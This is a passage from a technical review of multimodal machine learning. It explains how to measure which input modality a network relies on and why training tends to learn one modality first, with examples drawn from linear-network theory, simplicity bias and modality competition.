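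Different ways of averaging can lead to different conclusions about the same network. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts text, video and audio in ten models. Corrupting only the audio reduced accuracy by at most 1%, against 22% for text and 7% for video, which suggests that the models ignore audio. But the Shapley value of audio was negative in seven of the ten, which suggests that it harms them. The first test measures what audio adds when the text and video are clean. The Shapley value also includes cases where the text or video is already corrupted, when clean audio may well mislead the models.

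### Removing only the interaction

A network can rely heavily on both inputs and still treat them separately. To find out whether it does, Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, replace a trained network's scores with the closest scores that a sum of one text part and one image part could produce. Let s(t, v) be the network's score for some answer, given text t and image v. For the pair number i among N test examples, the additive projection is

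ŝ(tᵢ, vᵢ) = average over j of s(tᵢ, vⱼ) + average over j of s(tⱼ, vᵢ) − average over all pairs of s

The first average is this text's mean score across all images, and the second is this image's mean score across all texts. Both include the overall average, so subtracting it once prevents it from counting twice. The calculation runs the network on all N² text-image pairs, including texts and images that never occur together. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to the original scores in squared error.

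Suppose a network has learned XOR and gives the label "different" a score of +1 when its two input bits differ and −1 when they match. Each value of the first bit is paired equally often with a matching and a differing second bit, so its average score is zero. The same is true of the second bit, so the projection is zero for every pair, and accuracy falls from perfect to chance. When each input determines a different half of the label, the scores for the two halves can be added, so the projection doesn't lower accuracy.

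Hessel and Lee tested their projection, which removes interactions between the inputs, on artificial data where the label depended on the product of the two inputs. A neural network scored 99.0% and its projection 53.8%, with chance at 50%. On the balanced question-answering data, projecting LXMERT lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%, which means that much of its accuracy came from combining the question with the picture.

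Results were quite different on seven tasks that were not designed to require both inputs, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with an image. On six of the seven, the projection of the best network did about as well as the network itself. On one of the tweet datasets, a method that can model interactions between the inputs scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a purely additive one. Its projection scored 80.7%, so nearly all of its advantage came from finding a better additive solution.

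This finding applies to the particular networks, not to the tasks, which might contain interactions that none of the networks learned. With one bit per input, an additive function can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible logical rules, all except XOR and its opposite. Hessel and Lee sampled over five million logical circuits with three bits per input and found none that an additive function fitted perfectly.

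The projection also helps with noisy inputs, which have some synergy under Bertschinger's definition even though adding up the evidence is enough. For these inputs, projecting the best predictor does not reduce its performance. Hessel and Lee recommend that researchers report the accuracy of a constant guess, the unimodal networks, the best additive network, the best network of any kind, and that network's projection.

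### Comparing the encoders

Probes can also monitor a network while it trains. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* attaches a linear classifier to each encoder and blocks its gradients, so that the probe learns from the features without changing them. Every 20 training steps, the probes train on one half of a batch of examples and the researchers score them on the other half. A running average P̄ smooths each probe's accuracy, and the utilization gap is

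δ = max P̄ − min P̄

where the maximum and minimum are over the modalities. The table gives its value at the end of ordinary joint training, as an average over five runs.

| Dataset | Inputs | Utilization gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | Audio, video | 0.268 | 0.029 |
| CMU-MOSI | Text, audio, video | 0.222 | 0.047 |
| CH-SIMS | Text, audio, video | 0.178 | 0.086 |
| Twitter15 | Text, image | 0.150 | 0.096 |
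| Sarcasm | Text, image | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Audio, video | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| AVE | Audio, video | 0.017 | 0.009 |

The researchers treat datasets with a gap above 0.15 as highly imbalanced. This classification is reliable for datasets at the ends of the table but not for those in the middle. The gap for Twitter15 ranged from 0.019 to 0.260 across five runs, three of which were above the threshold, as were three of five for CH-SIMS. The gap also depends on when it is measured. On CREMA-D it was 0.473 after 25 passes through the data and 0.313 after 75. New probes trained on the saved CREMA-D networks scored 58.7% for audio and 46.1% for video, a gap of only 12.5 points. Gaps obtained in different ways are therefore not directly comparable.

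The gap compares one encoder with another, but the test for an under-trained encoder compares it with a unimodal network on the same modality. Invented networks A and B have similar gaps, 48 and 46 points, but only B has a fault. Encoders can also be under-trained when the gap is zero. In the network that named four emotions from loudness and smiling alone, both probes score 50%, yet both encoders are under-trained. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing* acknowledges that its method does not distinguish an under-trained modality from one that carries less information.

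### What unimodal and joint scores leave undetermined

Even if every network performed as well as the data allow, comparing unimodal and joint scores would not show how information about the answer is divided among the inputs.

The lowest achievable cross-entropy loss equals the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the input. Let L₀ be the loss of a predictor that knows only how common each label is, L₁ and L₂ the losses of the best unimodal networks, and L₁₂ that of the best joint network. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, use the fact that the drop from L₀ to any of the other losses is the information that the inputs give about the label. Substituting these drops into the earlier equation for R − S gives

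S − R = L₁ + L₂ − L₁₂ − L₀

So the four losses determine only this difference. Wen and colleagues note that an older measure, interaction information, mixes the two in the same way.

Two small tasks illustrate this. In the first, the inputs hold complementary parts of a two-bit label, one bit each, so U₁ = U₂ = 1 and R = S = 0. In the second, C, D and E are independent fair bits, one input is (C, D), the other is (C, E), and the label consists of C and the XOR of D and E. Here C is redundant and the XOR bit is synergistic, so R = S = 1 and U₁ = U₂ = 0. Both tasks have S − R = 0, the same losses in bits (L₀ = 2, L₁ = L₂ = 1 and L₁₂ = 0) and the same accuracies.

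| Test of the best possible network | Complementary parts | Shared bit and XOR bit |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| First input only | 50% | 50% |
| Second input only | 50% | 50% |
| Both inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Second input swapped between examples with the same label | 100% | 50% |
| Additive projection | 100% | 50% |

Unimodal and joint scores cannot distinguish these tasks, however exact the scores are. The last two rows can, because they test how the network uses the pairing. (The projection row assumes a network that scores the two halves of the label separately.) Swapping the second input between examples with the same label preserves each input's relation to the label and breaks only the link between the inputs. With complementary parts, the new second input contains the same bit as the old one. In the other task, it contains the right C but a random E, so the network has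 to guess the XOR bit.

The ambiguity is narrower on some tasks. None of the four parts can be negative, so redundancy is at most the smaller of the two unimodal drops in loss, and at least R − S when that difference is positive. If one input alone does not reduce the loss, redundancy must be zero and the scores determine all four parts.

The limits are fairly tight in a real case from Ma and Narayanan, who trained small networks on fixed image and text features for VQA, the balanced question-answering data. The loss was 4.83 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) with only the answer frequencies, 4.17 with the image alone, 2.68 with the question alone and 2.41 with both. These figures put S − R at −0.39, R between 0.39 and 0.66, and S between zero and 0.27. To choose a point within these ranges, they swapped questions between examples with the same most common answer. The loss rose by about 0.14,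 which they took as the synergy, S, leaving R at 0.53.

The swap only approximates Bertschinger's definition of synergy. It produces one of the many distributions that fit the single-input data, while the definition uses the one with the least joint information, so the estimate is too low. The network was not trained on swapped pairs, which pushes the estimate too high. Even so, 0.14 nats is about 0.2 bits, far below the 4.92 bits that the clustering method of Liang, Cheng and colleagues gave for VQA 2.0. The network may have missed synergy in the data, but the gap is further reason to doubt the larger figure.

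The predictions of unimodal networks contain more information than their scores. Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data*, point out that one can calculate redundant and unique information in Bertschinger's sense without any labelled pairs, since neither depends on which inputs occur together. In the two tasks above, it would be enough to see which labels each unimodal network confuses. In the task with complementary parts, one network confuses labels that differ in the second bit and the other confuses labels that differ in the first. In the task with a shared bit, both confuse the same labels. With the joint loss as well, one can calculate the synergy.

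Without labelled pairs, synergy can only be bounded. One lower bound uses how often the two unimodal networks disagree on the same example. If they disagree often and neither input has much unique information, synergy must explain the disagreement. The amount of disagreement alone does not determine synergy. Disagreement was 0.13 on the MIMIC hospital data and 0.12 on the MUStARD sarcasm data, but the estimated synergy was 0.01 bits on MIMIC and 0.44 on MUStARD. Liang, Cheng and colleagues had earlier estimated MUStARD's synergy at 0.30. On MIMIC, the disagreement came from information unique to the patient records.

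### Inputs the network has never met

A missing-modality test may give a network an input unlike anything in its training. A blank spectrogram, for example, differs from a recording of a quiet speaker, so a network may fail on it because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing.

Sui and colleagues found signs of this across 27 combinations of network design and dataset. They removed the image from joint text-and-image networks and compared them with text-only networks. In 26 of the 27, the joint network did best with both inputs, the text-only network came next, and the joint network without its image did worst. Removing the image lowered F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, by an average of 4.7 points, with drops ranging from 0.1 to 20.3.

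The text-only network had no image either, so missing information cannot explain why the joint network scored lower than it did. The cause could be an under-trained text encoder or a classifier that expects an image. The researchers favour an explanation of the second kind. The shortfall was larger where the layers that connect the two inputs had moved further from the corresponding layers of the text-only network, with a correlation of 0.91. This does not prove the cause, because a harder task might increase both.

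The training data also affect the test. Ma and Narayanan trained networks on mixtures of complete pairs and single inputs, with a learned placeholder for the missing input. With few complete pairs in the mixture, the networks predicted digits that needed only one input better when the placeholder replaced the other input than when both were present. The difference disappeared at about 8,000 complete pairs.

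Shuffling replaces an input with one from another example instead of a blank. Each input remains realistic, but the combination may not be. LXMERT scored 27.4% with shuffled questions, below the 31.4% from always giving the most common answer, because a wrong question lowers accuracy more than a missing one. A random replacement can come from the same class or a different one. *SHAPE* (2022) scores these cases separately because they have opposite effects, which can cancel in the average.

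The two kinds of test can therefore give different results for a network that has no fault. Suppose both inputs are copies of the label bit, and the network adds up equal scores from them. Blanking one input, so that it contributes a score of zero, leaves accuracy at 100% because the other input still decides every case. Shuffling it makes it contradict the other input half the time. The scores then tie and the network must guess, so accuracy falls to 75%. Blanking simulates a missing signal, as from a broken microphone, while shuffling simulates a wrong one, as from a microphone that picks up somebody else's voice.

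The removal method should match the failure of interest, and conclusions should be checked with more than one method. A probe is a useful third check because it runs the encoder only on ordinary inputs. In the invented network C, a probe on the video encoder scores 64%, which shows that the encoder works even though the network scores 30% when the audio is blank.

### Modalities that are hard to learn

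A low score does not prove neglect, because some inputs are difficult however one trains on them. *Confidence Falls Short* (Huang, Wu and Yang, 2026) used CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds to compare the direction in which training moved each encoder with the direction that would make its predictions more confident. The two directions were similar for audio but almost unrelated for video, even in networks trained on video alone. Joint training therefore does not fully explain video's lower confidence.

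Comparing the video probe with a video-only network answers this objection in principle, because both receive the same difficult input, but the video-only network may also be poor. Video alone scored 58.1% on CREMA-D in Xu and colleagues' experiments but 31.9% in Rheude and colleagues'. An encoder at 45% would look badly under-trained compared with the first network and excellent compared with the second. A unimodal network's accuracy is only a lower bound on what an encoder can learn, so the network has to be trained as carefully as the joint one, on the same data split.

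Another test is to change the training and repeat the probe. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* strengthened the gradients of the weaker encoder and damped those of the stronger one. On CREMA-D, this raised the video probe from 46.1% to 55.5%, so the original video encoder was evidently not at its limit. On CH-SIMS, the gap between the best and worst probes narrowed only from 13.7 to 13.0 points, and the paper suggests that sound and video are less informative there.

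That conclusion is weaker because the CH-SIMS networks used Adam, a training method that rescales each gradient by its recent size and so cancels most of the change. Other networks had also already extracted the input features, which left little for the encoders to learn. If a probe improves, the encoder was under-trained, but if it stays the same, the treatment may just not have worked.

### Averages over mixed examples

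A small average drop can hide a large drop on a few examples. Suppose audio alone settles 90% of clips, and in the remaining 10%, whether the speaker is sarcastic or sincere depends on the XOR of audio and video. A perfect joint network scores 100%. Without video it scores 95%, because it guesses half of the XOR clips correctly. The five-point drop suggests mild reliance on video, but the network needs video to do better than chance on one clip in ten.

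The remedy is to calculate the scores for groups of examples or for single examples. Shuffling the images lowered LXMERT's performance by 20.7 points on yes/no questions and by 44.1 points on questions with open answers, such as objects or colours. Gat and colleagues also score each example separately by averaging over several shuffled replacements. They used the examples with low image scores to find which question openings CSS had learned to respond to without using the image.

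Accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when the network's top answer does. Removing the video could lower a network's confidence in the right emotion from 95% to 55% without changing its accuracy. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) attributes inconsistent findings across studies to the use of accuracy and calls for measures that do not depend on it.

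*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) follows this approach and splits each prediction into an effect of the image, an effect of the text and an interaction. When the researchers corrupted one input in steps of 10%, its share of the prediction fell towards zero. The share at full corruption is not evidence for the method, because a fully corrupted input has no effect by construction. The paper presents the gradual decline as a sign of sensitivity, not as proof that the shares are right.

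Scores for single examples are also noisy. Hessel and Lee looked for examples where the interaction mattered by checking where the additive projection changed a network's answer. On the tasks where the projection did not lower accuracy, it agreed with the network on more than 95% of examples. Two copies of the same network trained from different random starts agreed on 96%, so most of the changed answers could be due to chance.

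## Why one modality is learned first

Accuracy tests can show that a trained network relies mostly on one input, but not how training led to this. The most exact explanation comes from a network simple enough to calculate when it learns each input. Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, show that the depth of fusion and a few averages over the data determine which modality such a network learns first and how much later it learns the other.

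### A network simple enough to solve

A deep linear network is a neural network without nonlinear activation functions between its layers. Its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can represent only what a single layer can. Its training is more complicated than a single layer's, because the overall weights on the inputs are products of the weights in successive layers. The update to each layer therefore depends on the current weights in the others.

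In the smallest example, each modality is a single number and each layer has one neuron per stream. A late-fusion network then computes

ŷ = a₂a₁x_A + b₂b₁x_B

where a₁ and b₁ act as the encoders. The total weights are W_A = a₂a₁ and W_B = b₂b₁. An early-fusion network sends both inputs to one shared neuron:

ŷ = v(a₁x_A + b₁x_B)

Both networks predict a number y, and every variable has a mean of zero. The loss is half the average squared error, so training depends on the data only through two sets of averages. The input correlation matrix Σ holds the averages of x_A², x_B² and x_A·x_B, written Σ_A, Σ_B and Σ_AB. The input-output correlation matrix holds the averages of y·x_A and y·x_B, written Σ_yxA and Σ_yxB. Real modalities consist of many numbers, so these averages become vectors and matrices with the same roles. Unlike correlation coefficients, the averages have no fixed range, so doubling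 every value of x_A doubles Σ_yxA.

### Why late fusion learns in two stages

Gradient descent changes the weights for an input in proportion to the correlation between that input and the remaining error. For the second input, this is

e_B = Σ_yxB − W_A Σ_AB − W_B Σ_B

In the late-fusion network, b₁ changes at the rate b₂e_B and b₂ changes at the rate b₁e_B. If both weights are zero, neither changes, however large e_B is. Suppose the network predicts the answer as well as it can from the first input alone while b₁ and b₂ are still zero. The gradient is then zero, although using the second input would lower the error. This is a saddle point, a flat place on the loss surface from which some directions lead down. There is another saddle point where the network has fitted the answer using only the second input and the weights for the first are zero.

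In the early-fusion network, b₁ changes at the rate v·e_B. Both inputs share v, so b₁ starts to grow as soon as learning the first input has made v large. The gradient is zero only where all weights are zero or where the network has the full solution using both inputs. Early fusion therefore has neither of the two single-modality saddles, and it learns both inputs at almost the same time.

Training usually starts from small random weights, close to the point where all weights are zero. A late-fusion network leaves this point by learning one modality, which Zhang and colleagues call A. It then stays for some time near the saddle where only A is fitted, because the weights for modality B are still tiny. The loss falls as the network learns A, levels off, and falls again as it learns B. The level stretch is the unimodal phase, when the network effectively uses only A.

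### How long the second modality waits

While all the weights are small, the error is nearly the whole answer, so e_A is close to Σ_yxA. The weights for A then grow exponentially, at a rate set by the size of Σ_yxA. Starting from size u₀, they reach their normal size at about

t_A = τ ln(1/u₀) / ‖Σ_yxA‖

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate and the double bars give the length of a vector, or the absolute value of a single number. The same formula applies to B at this stage, so the network first learns whichever modality has the larger input-output correlation.

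Once the network has learned A, W_A equals Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹. Part of B's correlation with the answer has disappeared from the error, because A already accounts for it. The remainder, Σ_yxB − Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB, sets the rate at which B's weights grow from then on. Adding the two stretches of growth and dividing by t_A gives the time ratio:

t_B/t_A = 1 + (‖Σ_yxA‖ − ‖Σ_yxB‖) / ‖Σ_yxB − Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB‖

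The numerator reflects how far B lags when the network finishes learning A, and the denominator is B's growth rate afterwards.

Suppose the answer is y = x_A + x_B, where the inputs have standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a correlation coefficient of ρ. Then Σ_yxA = 4 + 2ρ and Σ_yxB = 1 + 2ρ, which differ by 3 for any ρ. The remaining correlation is (1 + 2ρ) − (4 + 2ρ)(2ρ)/4 = 1 − ρ², so the ratio is 1 + 3/(1 − ρ²).

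| Correlation between inputs (ρ) | Σ_yxA | Σ_yxB | Left for B once A is learned | t_B/t_A | Share of the answer's variance explained by A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 5 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.19 | 16.8 | 98% |

If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start at 0.0001, B's weights have grown only to about 0.001 when A's reach their normal size. B's weights grow during the plateau, but this barely affects the loss until near its end.

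The ratio can rise without the network learning B any later. Going from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.5 leaves t_B unchanged and only makes the network learn A sooner. At ρ = 0.9, t_B is almost three times as long as at ρ = 0. The wait also matters less at ρ = 0.9, because the remaining correlation, which in this example equals the squared error that B could still remove, is smaller. Stopping on the plateau leaves 20% of the variance unexplained at ρ = 0 and 2% at ρ = 0.9.

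Correlated inputs also distort the weight on A during the unimodal phase. The correct weight is 1, but it settles at 1 + ρ/2, or 1.45 at ρ = 0.9, because the network attributes to A the part of B that A predicts. Zhang and colleagues call this mis-attribution. With a negative correlation, the weight settles below 1. Once the network has learned B, the weight on A returns to 1, so reliance measured during the unimodal phase would misrepresent the final network.

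When the inputs are fully redundant, the denominator shrinks to zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with an x_A that was always exactly twice x_B. The answer x_A + x_B was then 1.5x_A, and the late-fusion network learned a weight of 1.5 on A, reached zero error and never learned B. Like the imagined emotion network that learned only the voice, it lost no accuracy on intact inputs. (With incomplete redundancy, the theory predicts a finite wait, though a real training run can end first or overfit in the meantime.)

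### The faster modality is not always the more useful one

The order in which a network learns modalities depends on the input-output correlation, so the modality it learns first may not be the one that lowers the error most. Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch superficial modality preference.

If the standard deviations are still 2 and 1, the inputs are uncorrelated, and the answer is y = 0.4x_A + x_B, then the input-output correlations are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for A and 1 for B. The network therefore learns A first, and B takes 1.6 times as long. But A contributes only 0.4² × 4 = 0.64 to the variance of the answer, while B contributes 1, so the first drop in the loss removes 39% of the error. Learning B first would have removed 61%.

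For two uncorrelated single-number inputs, with true weights w_A and w_B and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, the network learns A first although B contributes more whenever

σ_B²/σ_A² < w_A/w_B < σ_B/σ_A

In the example, 0.4 lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The inequality shows that the order of learning depends on the units of the inputs. If we halve every value of x_A and double its weight to 0.8, the answer and the information in the data stay the same, but the correlation for A falls to 0.8 and the network learns B first.

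More generally, the mismatch cannot occur if every number in each modality has a variance of one and no two numbers within a modality are correlated, because the two conditions for the mismatch then contradict each other. Ordinary preprocessing does not meet this requirement, since it rescales each pixel or audio feature separately and leaves neighbouring pixels correlated.

*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) applies the theory to a two-layer network that concatenates the features of two sensors, and its toy task shows the same mismatch. *PDMP* describes a similar distinction in ordinary networks, calling the modality with the better unimodal network "performance-dominant" and the one with the better branch inside the joint network "optimization-dominant". On CREMA-D, it finds that video is stronger alone but audio is ahead inside the joint network.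 This would be superficial preference on real data only if video is in fact stronger alone, which the results of Rheude and colleagues contradict.

### Greedy learning in larger networks

Wu and colleagues proposed the greedy learner hypothesis, that a joint network relies on the modality it learns fastest. They had already tested it on convolutional networks with one branch per modality, trained to minimise the sum of the branches' losses.

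Wu and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each training example contained a gray image and a coloured image, and the colour was a strong clue to the digit. In the validation data, the colour was only a weak clue. A network given only the gray images scored 99.1%, one given only the coloured images scored 41%, and one given both scored 45.3%. The joint network had learned to depend on the colour, which was no longer reliable.

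This is a large loss of joint accuracy, though the experiment's design exaggerates what would happen on ordinary data. The cue was useful during training, and nothing in the training data showed that it would later fail. The joint prediction also averages two branches, one of which reads the coloured image directly. On the other two datasets, many joint networks also relied unequally on their inputs, but joint training was slightly more accurate than the best unimodal network. It scored 90.1% against 89.3% at recognising 3D objects from front and rear views, and 79.8% against 77.6% at recognising hand gestures.

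In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave each network the same input twice. They trained between 27 and 80 networks for each combination of dataset and inputs, varying the learning rate and the random starting weights, and compared the branches by their conditional utilization rates. Many networks given identical inputs still relied far more on one copy than on the other, but the favoured copy varied, so the average difference was about zero. With two different inputs, the average difference was about 0.3 on the digits, 0.1 on the 3D objects and, as noted above, 0.4 on the gestures. Training can therefore produce a lopsided network even when nothing in the data favours either side, and a difference between the inputs makes one particular side dominate more often.

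The linear equations suggest how that could happen. Two copies of one input have equal correlations with the answer, so they differ only in their random starting weights. If one branch of a two-layer late-fusion network starts with weights 10% larger, it keeps that 10% lead throughout training. With three layers per branch, the weights in each layer grow in proportion to the square of their current size, so the larger branch pulls further ahead. If the weights in each layer start at 0.011 in one branch and 0.010 in the other, the second branch's weights have reached only about 0.1 when the first's reach 1. A branch's total weight is the product of its three layers' weights, so the second copy then has about a thousandth of the total weight of the first. This is only a possible cause in Wu and colleagues' networks, which had nonlinear layers and exchanged information between branches.

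One test of the role of speed uses a measure called "conditional learning speed". For each branch, it compares the total size of the updates to weights that bring in the other modality with the total for the branch's own weights. The size of an update is the squared gradient divided by the squared weight. Differences in this speed had nearly the same distribution across networks as differences in utilization. This agrees with the hypothesis, but both measures come from the same networks, and the match does not establish that speed causes reliance.

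Regularization, which penalises large or numerous weights to prevent overfitting, made the imbalance worse. Wu and colleagues added an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, which pushes many weights to zero. They trained three networks on the 3D objects for each of ten values of λ from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. From about 10⁻⁵ upward, a larger penalty produced a larger imbalance. This is probably because the front and rear views are nearly interchangeable, with unimodal accuracies of 89% and 88%, so a network can drop one view and set many weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. The test used only one dataset, and the effect might differ where each view contains something the other lacks.

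### Simplicity bias

In the linear theory, correlations and scale determine how fast a network learns an input. In a nonlinear network, speed also depends on how complex the cue is. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, and sometimes learn only the simple ones. This is called simplicity bias.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which features networks learn, using images that each had a shape, a texture and a colour. Linear classifiers could already read all three features from the upper layers of an untrained network, colour most accurately and texture least. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on data in which either of two features was enough to determine the label. One feature was always much easier to read from the trained network than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape,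 and shape was easier than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, the less readable feature was harder to read than it had been in the untrained network.

They also tested whether networks would rely on an easy cue over a more reliable one. The input was 32 bits. The first 16 contained an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract, and the last 16 contained a cue that required computing an XOR. The XOR cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the reliability of the easy cue varied. Even when the easy cue was only 80% reliable, a five-layer network relied on it more than on the XOR cue. If the two cues err independently, the best predictor follows the XOR cue whenever they disagree, so relying more on the easy cue lowers accuracy.

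The two halves of the list are like two modalities that enter through the same first layer, so early fusion does not remove the preference for the easier input. The same is true of images. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half determined the label completely, but every network based its predictions on the digit alone. Larger networks, regularization and ensembles did not change this. The 2026 paper reports networks that did use the photograph, obtained by treating the leading components of the learned weights as the important features, so the preference comes from standard training and not from a limit on what the networks can represent.

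*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates predictivity, how well a feature indicates the label, from availability, how easily a network can extract it. On synthetic data, availability led networks with a nonlinear activation function to learn shortcuts. On bird photographs in which the bird was always 99% predictive and the background's predictivity varied, networks responded to the background more than an ideal classifier would. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects availability to learning speed through the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. A feature counts as available if it lines up with the patterns that this kernel makes a network learn fastest.

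The amount of data may also matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the total to minimize is the length of a rule plus the length of the corrections for the examples it gets wrong. A more complicated rule reduces this total only when it shortens the corrections by more than its own extra length. Replacing an 80%-reliable cue with a 90%-reliable one saves about 0.25 bits of corrections per example, or about 65 bits over the 256 training examples that Hermann and Lampinen used and 2,500 bits over 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the same order as ideal compressors. If this also holds across modalities, more data should help the harder modality.

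### From linear networks to ReLU and attention

Like any additive network, a linear network cannot learn the XOR task. If x_A and x_B are each +1 or −1 at random and the answer is their product, both input-output correlations are zero, so the network learns to use neither input. The theory also assumes small starting weights and plain gradient descent with small steps, whereas large networks are often trained with other optimizers, such as Adam.

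Some predictions also hold in nonlinear networks. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same time ratios in two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation function when the answer was still a linear function of the inputs. They also trained deeper networks to recognise a digit from two images. Noise covered the second image in 60% of examples and the first in 20%, and the remaining 20% were clean. The table gives the time the network took to reach 50% accuracy from the later-learned image alone, divided by the time for the earlier one, averaged over five runs.

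| Layer where the two images join | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (early fusion) | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 6.38 | 2.53 |

The linear theory predicts this trend. Learning the first modality enlarges the weights in the layers after fusion, which speeds up learning of the second. The more layers the two modalities share, the shorter the unimodal phase. A purely late-fusion linear network has no shared layers, and adding depth slows both modalities by the same factor.

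Early fusion did worse when one modality needed a complicated encoder of its own. Zhang and colleagues set the answer to x_A plus the XOR of two numbers that both belonged to modality B. Late-fusion ReLU networks always learned this task, while early-fusion networks struggled to form the XOR features. When x_A had a large variance, some early-fusion networks used x_A alone and stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that fusing earlier shortens the unimodal phase but produces worse features for each modality.

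A later theory covers a wider range of networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that networks can move from one saddle to the next, adding one or a few effective units each time. A unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head (a component that sets how much each part of the input influences the others). In this theory, a function is simple if a network with few units can compute it.

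The cause of the separate stages depends on the architecture. In linear networks, the stages are separate because the correlations in the data differ in strength, so making them equally strong removes the plateaus between stages. In a simplified form of self-attention, the growth of each head depends on its current size, as in the three-layer example above, so the head with the largest starting weights gets ahead. Making the correlations equal then shortens the plateaus but does not remove them. Adding heads also shortens them, while adding neurons to a linear network has little effect. If heads specialise in different modalities, the order of learning in an attention network could depend partly on chance, but that is an extrapolation from this theory.

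The staged pattern does not always appear. Large random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and networks with tanh activation do not generally show the full sequence. The analysis of training over time covers only two-layer networks, although simulations of many deeper networks also show stages. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) extend part of the analysis to deep ReLU networks that start from small weights. They prove that the best route away from the first saddle has one dominant direction in the deeper layers.

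Attention can also widen the gap between modalities after one gets ahead. *RollingQ* (2025) tracked the gradients reaching the audio and video encoders in networks that fuse the two modalities by attention, on CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds. Midway through training, attention concentrated on audio and the audio encoder's gradient rose sharply, while the video encoder's gradient never exceeded it. As the loss fell, both gradients shrank, so the video encoder had little left to learn from.

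Learning one modality first can also help the second. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to label a new item by matching it to labelled examples in the same input. After training on highly varied data from one modality, the networks needed surprisingly little variety in the other to do the task across both. The matching mechanism from the first modality extended to the second, much as shared layers shorten the unimodal phase in a linear network.

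## Why the second modality may never be learned

The linear theory predicts only a delay in learning the second modality, unless the inputs are fully redundant. Yet real networks can fit their training data almost perfectly while one encoder remains far worse than one trained on its modality alone. Researchers have proposed three explanations. One encoder's small early lead can grow until the other stops learning, the first modality can leave too little error for the second to learn from, and a poor input early in training can do lasting damage.

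### Modality competition

In the proof behind the term "modality competition", Huang and colleagues use artificial data with two modalities and K classes. Each modality has one feature per class, and an input is a weighted sum of a few features plus noise. In a "sufficient" example, the feature of the correct class has the largest weight. In an "insufficient" example, features of wrong classes outweigh it, so that modality alone is misleading. For example, the voice in a clip of an angry person might show stronger signs of joy than of anger. The face in the same clip can still be sufficient, so a network that had learned both modalities could classify the clip correctly.

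The network uses late fusion. Each encoder is a single layer with a small group of neurons for each class, and a class's score is the sum of its neurons' outputs across both encoders. The neurons use a smoothed ReLU, whose output is proportional to x^q for small inputs x, where q is at least 3, and linear for larger inputs. A neuron that barely responds to a feature therefore receives a very weak gradient.

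Let Γ be the alignment between a class's feature in one modality and the neuron that best matches it. In the first phase of training, each step changes it by approximately

Γ → Γ + η·d·Γ^(q−1)

where η is the learning rate and d measures how strong the feature is in the sufficient examples. With q = 3, alignment grows in proportion to its own square, as the weights did in the three-layer linear branches, so the gap between the modalities widens. The modality with the larger starting value of Γ·d^(1/(q−2)) wins.

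Suppose q = 3 and the voice has the stronger signal, with d = 1.5 against 1 for the face. The random starting weights happen to give the voice an alignment of 0.010 and the face 0.020. Multiplying signal by alignment gives 0.015 for the voice and 0.020 for the face, so the network learns the face first despite its weaker signal. By the time the face's alignment reaches 1, the voice's has risen only to about 0.04.

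In the second phase, the winning modality's neurons reach the linear part of the activation function and the loss falls. The losing modality's alignment stays near its starting level until the training loss has almost converged. The modalities compete separately for each class, so a network could learn anger from the voice and joy from the face. This fits the product-classification experiment, in which the jointly trained image encoder scored zero on only some classes.

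Huang and colleagues prove that a unimodal network reaches zero training error and a test error of about μ, the share of insufficient examples in its modality. The joint network also reaches zero training error, but one of its encoders usually learns poor features. This can happen to either encoder, even one with a much stronger signal, although it tends to happen less often to the stronger one.

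When tested alone, the losing encoder has an error of at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The paper describes this as almost random guessing, but random guessing has an error of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at least 1%, while random guessing has an error of 99%.

The joint network's own test error is approximately

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

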